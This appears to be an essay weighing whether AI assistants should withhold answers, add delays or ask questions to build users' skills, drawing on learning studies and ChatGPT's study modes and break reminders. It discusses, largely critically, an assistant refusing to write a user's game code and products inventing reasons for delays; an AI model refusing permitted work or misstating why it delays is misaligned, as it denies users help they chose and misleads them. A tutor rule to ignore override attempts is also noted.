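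After a warm-up, participants had up to 35 minutes to write a timer that prints each passing second while other functions run, and a program that retrieves records and handles missing ones. Everyone had instructions and could search the web. A randomly chosen half also had an assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that could see their code and write the complete solution if they asked. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz, without AI, on debugging, reading code and the concepts behind Trio.

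The AI group averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the other group 67 percent, according to Anthropic's summary. The paper also reports a 17 percent difference, but the gap it gives, 4.15 points out of 27, is about 15 percent. The effect was roughly three-quarters of a standard deviation, with a p-value of 0.01, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, which could easily be due to chance, but everyone in that group completed both tasks, while four of the 26 people without AI didn't.

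The gap was widest on debugging. The median participant without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one in the AI group, and more of those errors involved Trio itself. Shen and Tamkin think people learned by fixing them. Their data don't isolate this cause, but the explanation fits the assistant's claim that working out the logic yourself helps you understand it.

Seniority doesn't give janswist grounds to dismiss the claim either. Of the 52 participants, 29 had been coding for at least seven years, and the group without AI scored higher at every level of experience. The participants were new to Trio, much as he was new to games.

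How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a great deal. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and found six patterns:

| What the participant did with the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
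| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Had it debug or check the code again and again | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

The first three groups did about as well as the people without AI, or better. Five of the twelve people in those groups had the assistant write code for them, which is evidence against the assumption that users have to write code themselves to understand it. But the groups are tiny, and the participants chose how to use the assistant. The two people at the top may have been more curious than the four who pasted in the answer and moved on, and Anthropic warns in its summary that the analysis doesn't establish cause.

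The experiment also didn't test refusals. It compared people who had an assistant with people who had none, and the second group had a tutorial written for learners and a flat fee of $150. Someone whose assistant stops in the middle of a game has neither, and may give up or go elsewhere. The pilot studies suggest that going elsewhere is tempting. In the first, 35 percent of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway, and in the second, after stricter warnings, about a quarter did. Shen and Tamkin had to change recruitment platforms and check screen recordings to get a clean comparison.

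The study supports half of what the assistant claimed. People who had help learned less, at least as measured by a quiz minutes later. But the experiment lasted about an hour, which is too short to detect dependency that develops over months or years. Shen and Tamkin mention a study by Wiles and colleagues that comes somewhat closer to measuring it. Wiles and colleagues likened AI to an exoskeleton for consultants without technical training, who could do more technical work with it but lost that ability when they lost access. In Nussbaum's terms, the AI had expanded their combined capabilities without changing their internal ones.

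### Whether the skill is still worth protecting

A person who loses a skill, or never gains it, may be no worse off if he doesn't need it. Programmers have some reason to think this is happening to them. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged into its codebase in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. One employee hadn't personally written any code for about five months.

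Anthropic counts only the lines it can attribute to Claude, so the true share may be higher. But the company concedes that a count of lines measures quantity rather than quality, and Fortune (2026) points out that Anthropic was preparing to go public at the time, which gave it a motive to publish impressive numbers. Anthropic is also an AI company staffed by expert programmers, so the share at other employers may be much lower.

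Refusals also burden users more as assistants improve. Anthropic cites tests by the research organisation METR, in which the longest software tasks that Claude could complete about half the time went from four minutes of a person's work in March 2024 to 12 hours two years later. Writing a skid-mark effect yourself might take an evening, but if an assistant refused to do 12 hours' work, the lesson would have to be worth correspondingly more to justify the refusal.

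However, Anthropic's engineers still need to understand code. They direct Claude and review what it produces, and there is now so much to review that human reviewers have become a bottleneck. Shen and Tamkin left writing code out of their quiz, partly because they expected it to matter less, and tested skills that people need to supervise an AI, including debugging, where the AI group fell furthest behind. An Anthropic employee describes realising, on days when everything breaks and "I don't understand why", that "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

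AI may take over code review too. Anthropic already runs an automated reviewer over every proposed change, and estimates that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. The company expects Claude to write better code than its engineers within a year. If that happens, and Claude also becomes better at reviewing, practising programming now in order to supervise AI later will seem not worth the effort for many people. But if progress stalls before then, people who skipped the practice may regret it.

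The 80 percent figure can't settle this, because it measures who wrote the code and not what anyone learned. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, argues that the problem is general. Records of AI use show people drawing on expertise they already have, and controlled experiments measure learning only in narrow groups, so even together they can't establish whether AI is eroding skill formation across a population. Anthropic's engineers presumably learned to program mostly by programming. We don't know whether someone who starts now, with Claude writing nearly everything, will be able to judge its work in ten years. Fan proposes to find out by linking consenting users' records to tests they take unaided, while varying whether the AI gives answers, hints, feedback or evaluation.

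An individual user needn't wait for that research, because his need to learn depends on what he wants the code for. People who type the same request can have different needs. A computing student with an exam next week needs to be able to write the skid-mark effect without help. A parent making a game for a child's birthday doesn't need that skill and won't miss it afterwards. A developer who plans to sell the game and keep it running for years needs to understand the code, or to be confident of always having an assistant that can repair it.

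janswist had said that he wanted to try the tool and save some typing, which counts in favour of writing the code, and that he might try to make money, which counts a little in favour of understanding it. But he said so on the forum, after the refusal. Nothing he posted suggests that the assistant had asked. One line would have been enough to find out whether he wanted to learn how the effect worked or just wanted it in the game, and if he only wanted it in the game, the possible loss of a lesson was his to accept.

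## Tutors that hold back the answer

A person who opens a tutoring program usually wants to learn, whereas nobody asked janswist whether they did. That makes tutoring the most favourable case for withholding answers. But the justification still depends on her learning more when the program refuses her an answer, and on her having agreed to the refusal by wanting to learn.

### Desirable difficulties

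Much of the psychological case for withholding answers comes from Robert and Elizabeth Bjork of the University of California, Los Angeles. They define a *desirable difficulty* as a condition that makes practice harder or slower but improves later retention or transfer. In *Introducing Desirable Difficulties Into Practice and Instruction*, Bjork and Bjork (2023) recommend varying the conditions of practice, mixing topics instead of studying them in blocks, spacing out sessions, and using tests instead of rereading. A tutor that holds back an answer relies on a related difficulty, *generation*, in which the learner has to produce a fact or procedure instead of being shown it.

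The evening student could use several of these on her essay. She could list the causes of the war from memory, list them again three days later, and write her own thesis before looking at anyone else's. She might well feel the work was going badly.

The Bjorks explain this feeling by distinguishing *retrieval strength*, how easily a memory comes to mind now, from *storage strength*, how firmly the person has learned it. According to Psychology in Action's *Desirable Difficulties in the Classroom*, easy study can raise retrieval strength without the deeper processing that builds storage strength, so people do well at the end of a session and forget soon afterwards. A learner who judges a method by how well she does at the end of a session will tend to prefer the easy one. This gives a tutor some reason to doubt her judgment when she asks for easier practice.

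However, a difficulty helps only a learner who can overcome it. Bjork (2016), in *Desirable Difficulties Perspective on Learning*, says that she needs enough prior knowledge and enough cues to succeed in generating the answer. The best level of difficulty therefore depends on what she has already learned (Bjork and Bjork, 2021). The material matters too. In science lessons, spacing and mixing topics can improve retention but sometimes make it harder to grasp general principles, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Science of Learning and the Learning of Science*.

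The Bjorks titled their 2011 chapter *Making Things Hard on Yourself, But in a Good Way*. A learner who follows that advice sets her own difficulties. In their 2023 essay, they also recommend making things hard on one's students or children, in which case the teacher or parent decides how hard.

### An experiment in Turkish classrooms

In the autumn of 2023, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested two AI maths tutors, both built on OpenAI's GPT-4, in a study of nearly a thousand students at a large Turkish high school. Their 2024 paper, *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025. About fifty classes had four 90-minute sessions each. In each session, a teacher went over a topic, the students worked through practice problems, and then they sat an exam without books or computers. Every exam problem resembled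 one they had practised, and the practice and the exam both counted towards their grades.

The researchers randomly assigned the classes to three groups, as far as the timetable allowed. The control group practised with course notes and a textbook. The "GPT Base" group also had a chatbot much like ChatGPT. An early version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, includes the chatbot's instructions, which were to tutor the student and follow her instructions carefully. The chatbot usually gave students an answer when they asked for one.

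The "GPT Tutor" group had a chatbot with much stricter instructions. It had to ask for the student's work so far and give no help until she supplied it. It was then supposed to reveal as little as possible, adding more if she was still stuck, but never give the full solution. It also had to ignore any attempt to override these rules. The researchers gave it the correct solution and teachers' notes on common mistakes. For example, if a student had made no progress on a problem about the equation of a parallel line, it was supposed to start by asking what she knew about the slopes of parallel lines.

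The scores below are out of 100. For each of the two AI groups, the score is the control group's average plus the estimated effect of that group's chatbot.

| Group | Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Notes and textbook | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | The same, and a chatbot that gave answers | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | The same, and a chatbot that gave only hints | 64.5 | 31.7 |

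With GPT Base, students did 48 percent better than the control group in practice and 17 percent worse in the exam. With GPT Tutor, they did 127 percent better in practice and about the same in the exam. GPT Tutor therefore avoided the loss in exam performance but didn't produce a gain. A simple comparison of exam scores between GPT Tutor students and the control group gives a 95 percent confidence interval from 3 points worse to about 2 points better, so a large benefit is unlikely.

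Whether holding back the answer was worthwhile therefore depends on what the students would otherwise have used. The guarded tutor was better than an ordinary chatbot, but students could have done as well on the exam with a textbook. The 127 percent figure measures only what they could do while using the tutor. These results give little reason to introduce a guarded tutor in a school that can keep AI out of the classroom, but more reason in one whose students already use chatbots for homework.

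The Bjorks' work suggests that an exam straight after practice may miss benefits that appear only later. But the control group had the hardest practice, getting less than a third of the marks, and GPT Tutor made practice easier. Its null result therefore isn't a clean test of desirable difficulties.

The experiment can't separate the effect of withholding answers from GPT Tutor's other advantages either. When Bastani and colleagues repeatedly asked GPT Base for the answers to the practice problems, it was right only 51 percent of the time, while GPT Tutor had the solutions in its instructions. They think the main harm came from copying rather than errors. GPT Base's faulty reasoning lowered practice scores but had no detectable further effect on the matching exam problems. In the fourth session, students' most common first message to GPT Base was a request for the answer, while with GPT Tutor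 it was their own attempt. This is good evidence of copying, but no group had a chatbot that used the teachers' notes and gave full solutions, so we don't know how much of GPT Tutor's protection against harm came from the notes.

These students also lost surprisingly little when the tutor refused to give them the answer. They had a good reason to want it, since practice counted towards their grades, yet they earned more practice marks with GPT Tutor than with GPT Base. Copying from a more accurate chatbot would have earned higher marks, and the refusals might then have deprived students of something they cared about.

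The students misjudged how the chatbots affected their learning. Those with GPT Base didn't think they had learned less than the control group, and those with GPT Tutor overestimated how well they had done in the exam. The GPT Tutor group would have given up nearly four more minutes of exam time than the control group to have AI help. A developer who relied on satisfaction ratings would have missed the harm from GPT Base and wrongly concluded that GPT Tutor helped.

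There is some evidence that a tutor that holds back answers can improve learning, beyond just avoiding harm to it. Edutopia describes a physics tutor at Harvard that its designers told to give one step at a time, and students learned more with it in less time than in class. But a class differs from a chatbot in pace and much else, so this doesn't show that holding back caused the gain. Computing's *Publisher withdraws study claiming ChatGPT boosts learning* reports that in April 2026 Springer Nature retracted a broader analysis, covering 51 earlier studies, because of discrepancies in it. The analysis had claimed large benefits from ChatGPT.

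### Help on demand and help rationed by the system

In the Turkish classrooms, staff made sure that nobody opened another website. Most learners have no such supervision, but arguably those who want to improve will ask for answers sparingly. Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani tested whether they do in a 12-week chess programme. Glessmer (2026) reports in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025) on how Self-Regulated AI Use Hinders* that 216 chess club members took part, all with at least a year of training. They were paid $10, plus bonuses of up to $150.

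In the experiment Poulidis describes in *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, everyone played against a chess program that adjusted to their level. At critical moments, the program alerted them that there was a best move to find, without revealing it. After they moved, it either confirmed that they had found the move or showed them the one they had missed and explained why it mattered. The only difference between the two randomly assigned groups was that one also had a button that revealed the best move at any time.

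The players with the button improved by 30 percent and those without it by 64 percent, according to INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*. Players with the button pressed it about five times a game in the first week and 11 times by the twelfth, and they completed 24 percent fewer training games. The loss in learning was smaller for more motivated players, but no smaller for stronger players than for beginners. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning* adds that the gap remained in tests weeks after training ended.

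The players knew what they were doing. One said that the button "won't win me games against humans later on". This is a problem for the argument that an assistant should tell users about a risk and let them decide. London and Heidari's account would forbid withholding help wherever a warning would be enough, but these players already knew what a warning would have said. Their choices also weren't involuntary in any obvious sense that would justify soft paternalism, since they weren't deceived, coerced or confused. An extra button can't harm a learner with perfect self-control, because she can ignore it, but these players kept using it to get through the next move even though they also wanted to improve.

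When players who had the button were asked what kind of training they would choose in future, 40 percent picked "no tips", the most common choice. Glessmer interprets this as a wish to avoid the temptation. If she is right, removing the button would respect what those players wanted on reflection, but removing it for everyone would override some of the other 60 percent, who chose something else.

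The result doesn't show that an assistant should never give answers on demand. Both groups improved more than club members who stayed out of the programme, though those members may have been less keen to improve. The button revealed the whole solution, so the experiment provides little evidence about a button that gives a hint. Hamsa Bastani suggests a 30-second delay or a limit on requests. Either would leave the learner more control than removing the button, but the experiment tested neither.

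Some learners do well when they control the help they get. *How Students Use AI Feedback Matters* (2025), a study of high-school physics, reports that letting one group of students say what they needed help with and what kind of help they wanted raised the results of high achievers by 0.378 standard deviations. The students could ask for an explanation of Newton's laws as well as for help with a question they had got wrong. This may be a safer choice to offer than a button for the next move.

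### Study modes in ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude

Education researchers distinguish *instrumental* help, which is just enough to let a learner continue, from *executive* help, which completes the problem or the next step for her. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) notes that executive help tends to be followed by poorer learning. The large AI companies now offer modes that answer requests for executive help with instrumental help.

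In July 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025) announced a tutoring mode for ChatGPT that promised step-by-step guidance instead of quick answers. The mode asks questions, offers hints and prompts the user to reflect. Axios' *ChatGPT's new study mode won't give you the answers* (2025) reports that if a student asks for the answer outright, ChatGPT reminds her that she will learn better by working it out herself. She can turn the mode on or off at any point in the conversation.

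Google launched Guided Learning in its assistant, Gemini, eight days later. Google's *Guided Learning in Gemini* says that the mode asks open-ended questions to start a discussion and adapts its explanations to the user. The company says elsewhere that the mode makes users do the work themselves. It runs on LearnLM, a family of models that Google has trained further for teaching. Tech & Learning's *Gemini’s Guided Learning Mode From Google AI* confirms that users select the mode themselves, and Maginative's *Google Launches Guided Learning for Gemini, Joining the AI Tutor Arms Race* confirms that they can easily go back to direct answers.

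The Decoder's *Guided Learning in Gemini uses questions and explanations to deepen understanding* notes that Anthropic already had a similar tool, Claude's learning mode. The mode first appeared in the company's product for universities and asks students how they would approach a problem before helping them.

Because users can leave so easily, these modes barely restrict anyone. But GPT Tutor may have been effective because students couldn't get the answer from another chatbot, and these modes lack that restriction. Furze (2025), an educator, predicts in *First Impressions of ChatGPT’s Study Mode* that students are just as likely to turn study mode off or use another platform. Only the companies could provide a reliable count of how often users leave mid-problem. The chess players make his prediction plausible, since they had paid incentives and a year of commitment to the game, and still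 pressed the button more each month.

Evidence on gentler tools is modest. *HelpCoach* (2026) tested a system that helps learners ask an AI for specific help while they solve problems. Its users gained 1.9 points on a knowledge test, compared with 1.2 in the comparison group. The paper describes this as improved retention, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.174). Users liked the tool, though as in Turkey, that doesn't show they learned more. One said that with ChatGPT they would have pasted in the whole problem and copied the response.

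### When wanting to learn counts as consent

If the evening student switches on study mode and then asks for a finished paragraph, ChatGPT's reminder does little to override her judgment. She chose to learn, chose a mode that withholds answers, and can leave it with a click. The reminder goes against one of her wishes but serves another that she expressed herself. Coaching tools that users can't simply switch off raise the harder question of whether an earlier choice like hers would justify refusing a user who has tried to leave.

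She has agreed only to difficulties that serve her aim. If she is practising how to build an argument and asks for the date of the assassination at Sarajevo, making her guess would not teach her what she came to learn. The chess results support a similar limit. Most of the harm came from requests for help with problems that were challenging but within the player's reach, while help with trivial or far too difficult problems did little damage. A tutor that withholds those answers too frustrates the learner without benefiting her. GPT Tutor does this when a student is still lost after several hints, because its rule is never to give a full solution.

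A tutor can also ask what kind of help the learner wants. In *Regulating the AI Tutor* (2026), 98 German ninth-graders chose their goals before starting a maths chat. The eight options included hints without answers, step-by-step examples and final solutions. A tutor that followed such a choice would withhold answers only when the student had asked for that, and could refuse less often when she wanted a worked example to study.

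Students assigned a tutor haven't given even this partial consent. The Turkish students weren't allowed to choose between the two chatbots, and their families' or teachers' wish that they learn isn't the same as their own. A school is justified in restricting them mainly because they are young and it is responsible for their education. Claassen's training-ground argument is strongest here. Schools also have a non-paternalistic reason for the restriction, since a grade is supposed to show what a student can do without help.

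Neither reason applies to an adult whose employer has locked her assistant into a learning mode so that she will improve. She may only want to finish a report. An adult taking a course is an intermediate case. By enrolling, the evening student accepts that her college will set exercises and judge her on work she does herself. But if she enrolled for the credit, that doesn't mean she has asked an AI company to make her a better writer.

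One user can therefore choose software that is imposed on another. Teachers can already put Guided Learning links into Google Classroom, and Furze expects that schools may one day be able to force students to use study mode. England's rule against full answers in classroom AI goes further by setting a standard for the product itself.

OpenAI launched study mode as a set of instructions added to an ordinary model. It conceded that this made the mode's behaviour inconsistent and planned to train the behaviour directly into its main models, presumably to make it more reliable. But if the trained behaviour also appeared when the mode was off, an adult who asked for a finished essay could also get a lesson she hadn't chosen, much as janswist did.

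## Questions and delays placed before AI advice

An insurance clerk who asks an assistant whether a claim looks fraudulent wants an answer, not training in how to spot fraud. If the assistant makes her wait, or asks for her own opinion first, it slows her down when she was hoping to save time. The usual reason for doing this is to reduce *overreliance*, which means accepting an AI's wrong advice when one would have done better alone.

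The remedy comes from medicine, where a *cognitive forcing function* is a checklist or pause that makes a doctor think again during diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested whether similar measures would work for AI advice. They showed 199 online workers photographs of meals. For each meal, participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and a low-carbohydrate substitute of similar flavour, choosing each from a list of about ten. A simulated AI suggested swaps, but on a quarter of the questions it failed to identify the ingredient with the most carbohydrate.

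In the two ordinary designs, the suggestion appeared at once with an explanation, and one of them also gave the AI's confidence when it was unsure. The other three designs were meant to force people to think:

- *Update*: participants chose an answer, then saw the suggestion and could change their minds.
- *Wait*: the message "AI is processing the image" stayed up for 30 seconds before the suggestion appeared.
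- *On demand*: the suggestion appeared only if participants clicked a button.

| Share of correct answers | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main source of carbohydrate, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Main source of carbohydrate, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Best complete swap, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Best complete swap, when the AI was wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

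When the AI was wrong about the main source of carbohydrate, people followed it 64 percent of the time with the ordinary designs and 48 percent with the forcing designs. Even with forcing, they did much worse on those questions than people who had no AI. Forcing did not improve performance across all the questions. The averages suggest that it made people slightly worse where the advice was right, which cancelled out the gain where it was wrong.

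Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. The evidence is mostly correlational. When the AI's advice was wrong, people did best with designs that they liked and trusted less. When the researchers compared forcing designs directly with the other type, people found the forcing designs more complex, but the differences in liking and trust could have been due to chance.

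They also divided participants by *need for cognition*, or how much they enjoy effortful thinking. On wrong-advice questions, forcing raised the share of best swaps from 2 to 11 percent among those who enjoy it more, and from 3 to 6 percent among the rest, though the smaller rise could be chance. Both groups got better at finding the main source of carbohydrate, by 21 and 17 points respectively, so keen thinkers gained more mainly in the harder half of the task, choosing the swap. Keen thinkers were also the group that liked the forcing designs less than the ordinary ones.

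A question or delay before AI advice might help the user make a better decision now, leave her with a stronger skill later, or give her a sense that the work is her own. Evidence for one of these effects isn't evidence for the others, and only the stronger skill is a gain in capability. The meal experiment measured participants' decisions, but not whether they became better at judging meals without help.

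### Better decisions now

*Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) points out that researchers have tested most remedies for overreliance on AI by having people make quick decisions with a right answer, such as choosing an ingredient from a list. They have done much less testing on writing, where people want to work without interruption.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested the use of questions with longer pieces of work. The 214 participants reviewed five writing tasks that an AI had already planned and drafted. In three of the tasks, both the plan and the draft contained a deliberate error. Before giving a final verdict, one group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan, another had to say what would happen if the plan's most important step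 failed or changed, and a third had to do both. A control group only clicked "Proceed".

People accepted faulty work least often when they got the assumptions question and most often when they got the what-if question. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant but small (a Cramér's V of 0.19, on a scale from 0 to 1). Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assumptions question was the most effective at reducing overreliance. However, neither group differed significantly from people who got no question, which is the comparison that matters when deciding whether to add friction. In a regression that adjusted for tasks and personal traits, the odds of accurate feedback with the assumptions question were less than half those of the control group, although the raw averages favored the assumptions question. Participants thought the what-if question was more helpful.

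Results from other studies that used questions are also mixed. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites earlier work in which questions that prompted people to reason about a language model's answer made them better at spotting flawed claims. But in *Engaging with AI* (2025), which tested reflective questions in high-stakes decisions, users still tended to follow the AI when it was wrong.

Delays seem to help only if people use them to think. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports that a forced ten-second pause after the advice appeared reduced overreliance and made decisions more accurate. The pause was used only when the user's trust in the AI was above 8 out of 10. When trust was low, displaying "AI is thinking..." for ten seconds before the advice didn't help, possibly because people had nothing to examine while they waited. Extra time isn't enough by itself. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people with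 more at stake deliberated longer but tended to rely more on wrong advice.

In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) had 240 people use GPT-4o for writing and advice tasks, with its answers starting after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. Of the 140 who noticed a delay, only five described using it productively, for example to plan their next request or reread the instructions. People rated the answers as more thoughtful after 9 or 20 seconds than after 2, and 43 of the 140 took the delay as a sign that the AI was thinking. The experiment didn't measure accuracy, but a delay that makes the same answer look more thoughtful could easily discourage people from checking it.

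The effect of delaying AI advice depends heavily on how much time the user has. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, asked 393 people to reach a decision on a civic question from a set of documents and defend it in an essay. Participants had either 10 or 30 minutes, and could use a language model at the start, throughout, near the end or not at all. Those who began on their own wrote better essays than those who had the model from the start when they had 30 minutes, but worse essays when they had 10. Making people think first can therefore lead to a worse decision if they are in a hurry.

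### Ownership and later skill

An assistant can also hold back its most useful function until the user has contributed something. In *Who Thinks First?*, Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026) tested this on 398 people who wrote a short essay about the four-day working week. One group had an assistant that would coach them from the start but wouldn't write for them until their draft contained a position and at least one supporting point. Other groups had an ordinary chatbot, no AI, or an assistant that unlocked its writing function after a similar delay, regardless of what they had written.

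The contribution lock made people spend almost five minutes longer on the essay than the ordinary chatbot did, and they reported more effort (5.15 against 4.47 on a seven-point scale). The assistant's wording made up 27 percent of their final text on average, compared with 47 percent with the ordinary chatbot. Even so, they weren't significantly more willing to publish the essay under their own names, and didn't report significantly more control or satisfaction.

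Everyone then judged eight AI-written passages about the same sources, without an assistant. The lock group took 17.4 minutes and the chatbot group 22.2, which made their total time on the study about the same. Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly. When people in the lock group spotted a flaw, they correctly identified its type 90 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for the chatbot group, but their advantage across all the flawed passages could be due to chance.

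People with the timed lock took 20.3 minutes, which suggests that having to contribute had more effect than having to wait. This comparison is weaker because Su and colleagues recruited that group separately, and 34 of its 94 members submitted their essays without ever getting the writing function.

Faster unaided work is this experiment's best evidence of a gain in skill, but the passages were about documents the participants had been reading minutes earlier, so they may just have known the material better. The same caution applies to Zhi and colleagues' finding that people with 30 minutes remembered less of the documents if they had the model from the start. Neither result shows whether someone will judge a new set of documents better next month.

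One of the few experiments that measured skill did not make participants wait for the AI's advice. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024), some of the 628 participants received explanations of how the AI's choice differed from the one a person would probably make. They became better at deciding on their own than participants whose explanations only justified the AI's choice, and their decisions with the AI were no less accurate. A developer who wants to build users' skills could therefore try this kind of explanation before adding delays.

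### What a 20-second delay costs

Suppose the insurance clerk makes 30 requests a day and her assistant delays each answer by 20 seconds. That comes to ten minutes a day, or about 37 hours over 220 working days.

Whether the delay is worth it depends on how often the assistant is wrong and what a mistake costs. Let $d$ be the delay, $w$ the share of answers that are wrong, $r$ the fall in the clerk's error rate on those answers, and $C$ the cost of one error, measured in time. The delay pays for itself if

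$$w \times r \times C > d.$$

The number of requests doesn't affect the result, because the time lost to delays and the time saved by avoiding errors both grow in proportion to it. In the meal experiment, the forcing designs cut errors about the main source of carbohydrate by 19 percentage points when the AI was wrong. If the delay worked as well and 5 percent of the assistant's answers were wrong, an error would have to waste at least 35 minutes to justify the delay. Seven minutes would be enough if 25 percent were wrong, as in the experiment, but it would take almost three hours if only 1 percent were wrong. The case for delaying every answer therefore gets weaker as assistants improve.

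Wrongly accusing a customer of fraud is probably worse than losing three hours of somebody's time, so this calculation may favour the delay for the clerk's claims, though not for her emails. But it overstates the benefit of the delay because it leaves out the good advice that people reject when they are made to think. In the meal experiment, the net gain over all questions was roughly zero, and a delay that doesn't reduce errors overall isn't justified, however harmful each error is.

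If the aim is to build the clerk's skill, her employer could instead use the 37 hours to teach her to recognise fraudulent claims. The delay is justified only if she would learn at least as much from it, which seems unlikely because so few of Tan and colleagues' participants did anything useful during theirs.

If the clerk gains nothing, the developer loses little. The clerk has a shorter lunch break, or her employer pays for ten minutes in which she does no work. A colleague who already checks every answer carefully loses just as much time and has less to gain. People also experience friction differently. In *Drag or Traction* (2026), a study of designers who used AI to develop ideas, some called deliberate friction "liberating" while others felt only that it slowed them down.

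The assistant would waste less of the clerk's time if it paused only when it was unsure or the stakes were high. If that happened on three of her 30 requests, she would lose one minute a day. Buçinca and colleagues recommend something like this in their meal study. They also suggest that people who get less enjoyment from thinking might benefit from stricter interventions and still accept them, since those participants didn't rate the forcing designs any worse. That is a poor reason to restrict them more. It would put the heaviest burden on the people who least want to do the thinking, based on a personality questionnaire. Not objecting to a design in a 15-minute study also isn't the same as consenting to it at work.

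### When friction stops being a nudge

A nudge has to leave every option easy to take, but every question takes a moment to read, so the difference between a nudge and a burden is one of degree. A reasonable test is whether the user can get past the question or delay in about the time it takes to notice it.

The on-demand button in the meal experiment passes because one click brings up the advice, but the 30-second wait fails because people had to wait before they could get it. Performance did not differ significantly between these designs, so a developer has little reason to choose the wait.

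Asking people to decide first is harder to classify because the effort depends on the task. Choosing an ingredient takes seconds, but people in the essay experiment had to work out a position and a supporting point. Nine of the 107 people with the contribution lock never unlocked the writing function, so the assistant withheld that help for the whole task. The user's deadline also matters, because starting alone is a much greater burden for someone with ten minutes than for someone with a free afternoon.

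The reason given for the friction also has to be true. The AI in the meal experiment was simulated and wasn't processing any image. This pretence is harmless in a study, but a product that invented a technical reason for a deliberate delay would be lying to its users, which Gerald Dworkin counts as a clear case of interference. A user who believes the assistant is busy also can't object to the delay or ask for it to stop.

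A short check can be soft paternalism, because a user who follows wrong advice usually doesn't know it is wrong. She wants the right answer, so the check serves her goal. But a delay on every answer also holds up people who already know the risk, and some of them may have decided that checking isn't worth the effort. *Is That Clear?* cites evidence that people rely less on bad advice when checking it becomes more worthwhile, which suggests that overreliance is partly a choice about effort.

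The clerk's assistant would still be nudging her if it asked for her view of a suspicious claim and offered a "skip" button. Having to skip the question 30 times a day would be a burden again, unless she could turn the questions off for good. If she could do neither, the assistant would be withholding help during the delay. If the developer did this to keep her judgment sharp, and she had said that she only wanted the answer, it would be hard paternalism, even if the delay lasted only 20 seconds.

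## ChatGPT's break reminders, rerouting and tone, and how users reacted

On 4 August 2025, OpenAI began showing ChatGPT users in long sessions a pop-up that read, "You've been chatting a while — is this a good time for a break?" Users could click one button to keep chatting or another labelled "This was helpful". OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) presents the reminder as a way of keeping users in control of their time. The reminder is a nudge, since users can dismiss it with a single click.

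In the same announcement, OpenAI said ChatGPT would soon stop giving an answer to questions like "Should I break up with my boyfriend?" It would instead ask the user questions and weigh pros and cons, which OpenAI called "guiding—not deciding".

An assistant that withholds its opinion so that the user will think for herself is trying to build an ability close to what Nussbaum calls practical reason. A woman who has just begun to doubt her relationship may well get more from questions than from a verdict. But a woman who has discussed hers with her sister for six months and wants a blunt outside opinion would get the same questions.

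OpenAI may also have had reasons that weren't paternalistic. ChatGPT gets only one person's account of a relationship, so its verdict might be worthless, and declining to guess doesn't override anyone's judgment. The company may also not want to be blamed for break-ups.

OpenAI says it worked with more than 90 physicians to develop ways of evaluating complex conversations, and that it was setting up an advisory group on mental health, youth development and human-computer interaction. Psychiatrists know a lot about recognising a crisis, but they have less authority to decide whether a competent adult should get a direct answer to a question about her boyfriend.

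### Three purposes

OpenAI made several other changes over the following months, and users often objected to them all at once. But the changes had different purposes, and only those meant to strengthen users' own judgment or independence promote capabilities. Going mainly by the reasons OpenAI gave, they can be sorted as follows:

| Date | Change | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Break reminders | Independence |
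| August 2025 (announced) | Questions instead of verdicts on personal dilemmas | Judgment |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 replaces GPT-4o | Technical and commercial |
| September 2025 | Some sensitive messages go to a different model | Protection from acute harm |
| October 2025 | Written guidance against encouraging isolation or emotional reliance | Independence |
| February 2026 | ChatGPT loses GPT-4o for good | Technical and commercial |
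| March 2026 | Fewer refusals and less moralising | Commercial, in response to complaints |

OpenAI may have replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 partly for users' own good. Its *Model Release Notes* describe GPT-5 as simplifying ChatGPT into a single system that switches between models automatically. But according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), the company also listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o.

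### Sending messages to a different model

OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2 September 2025) announced that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. Reasoning models spend longer on each answer and, in OpenAI's tests, follow safety guidelines more consistently.

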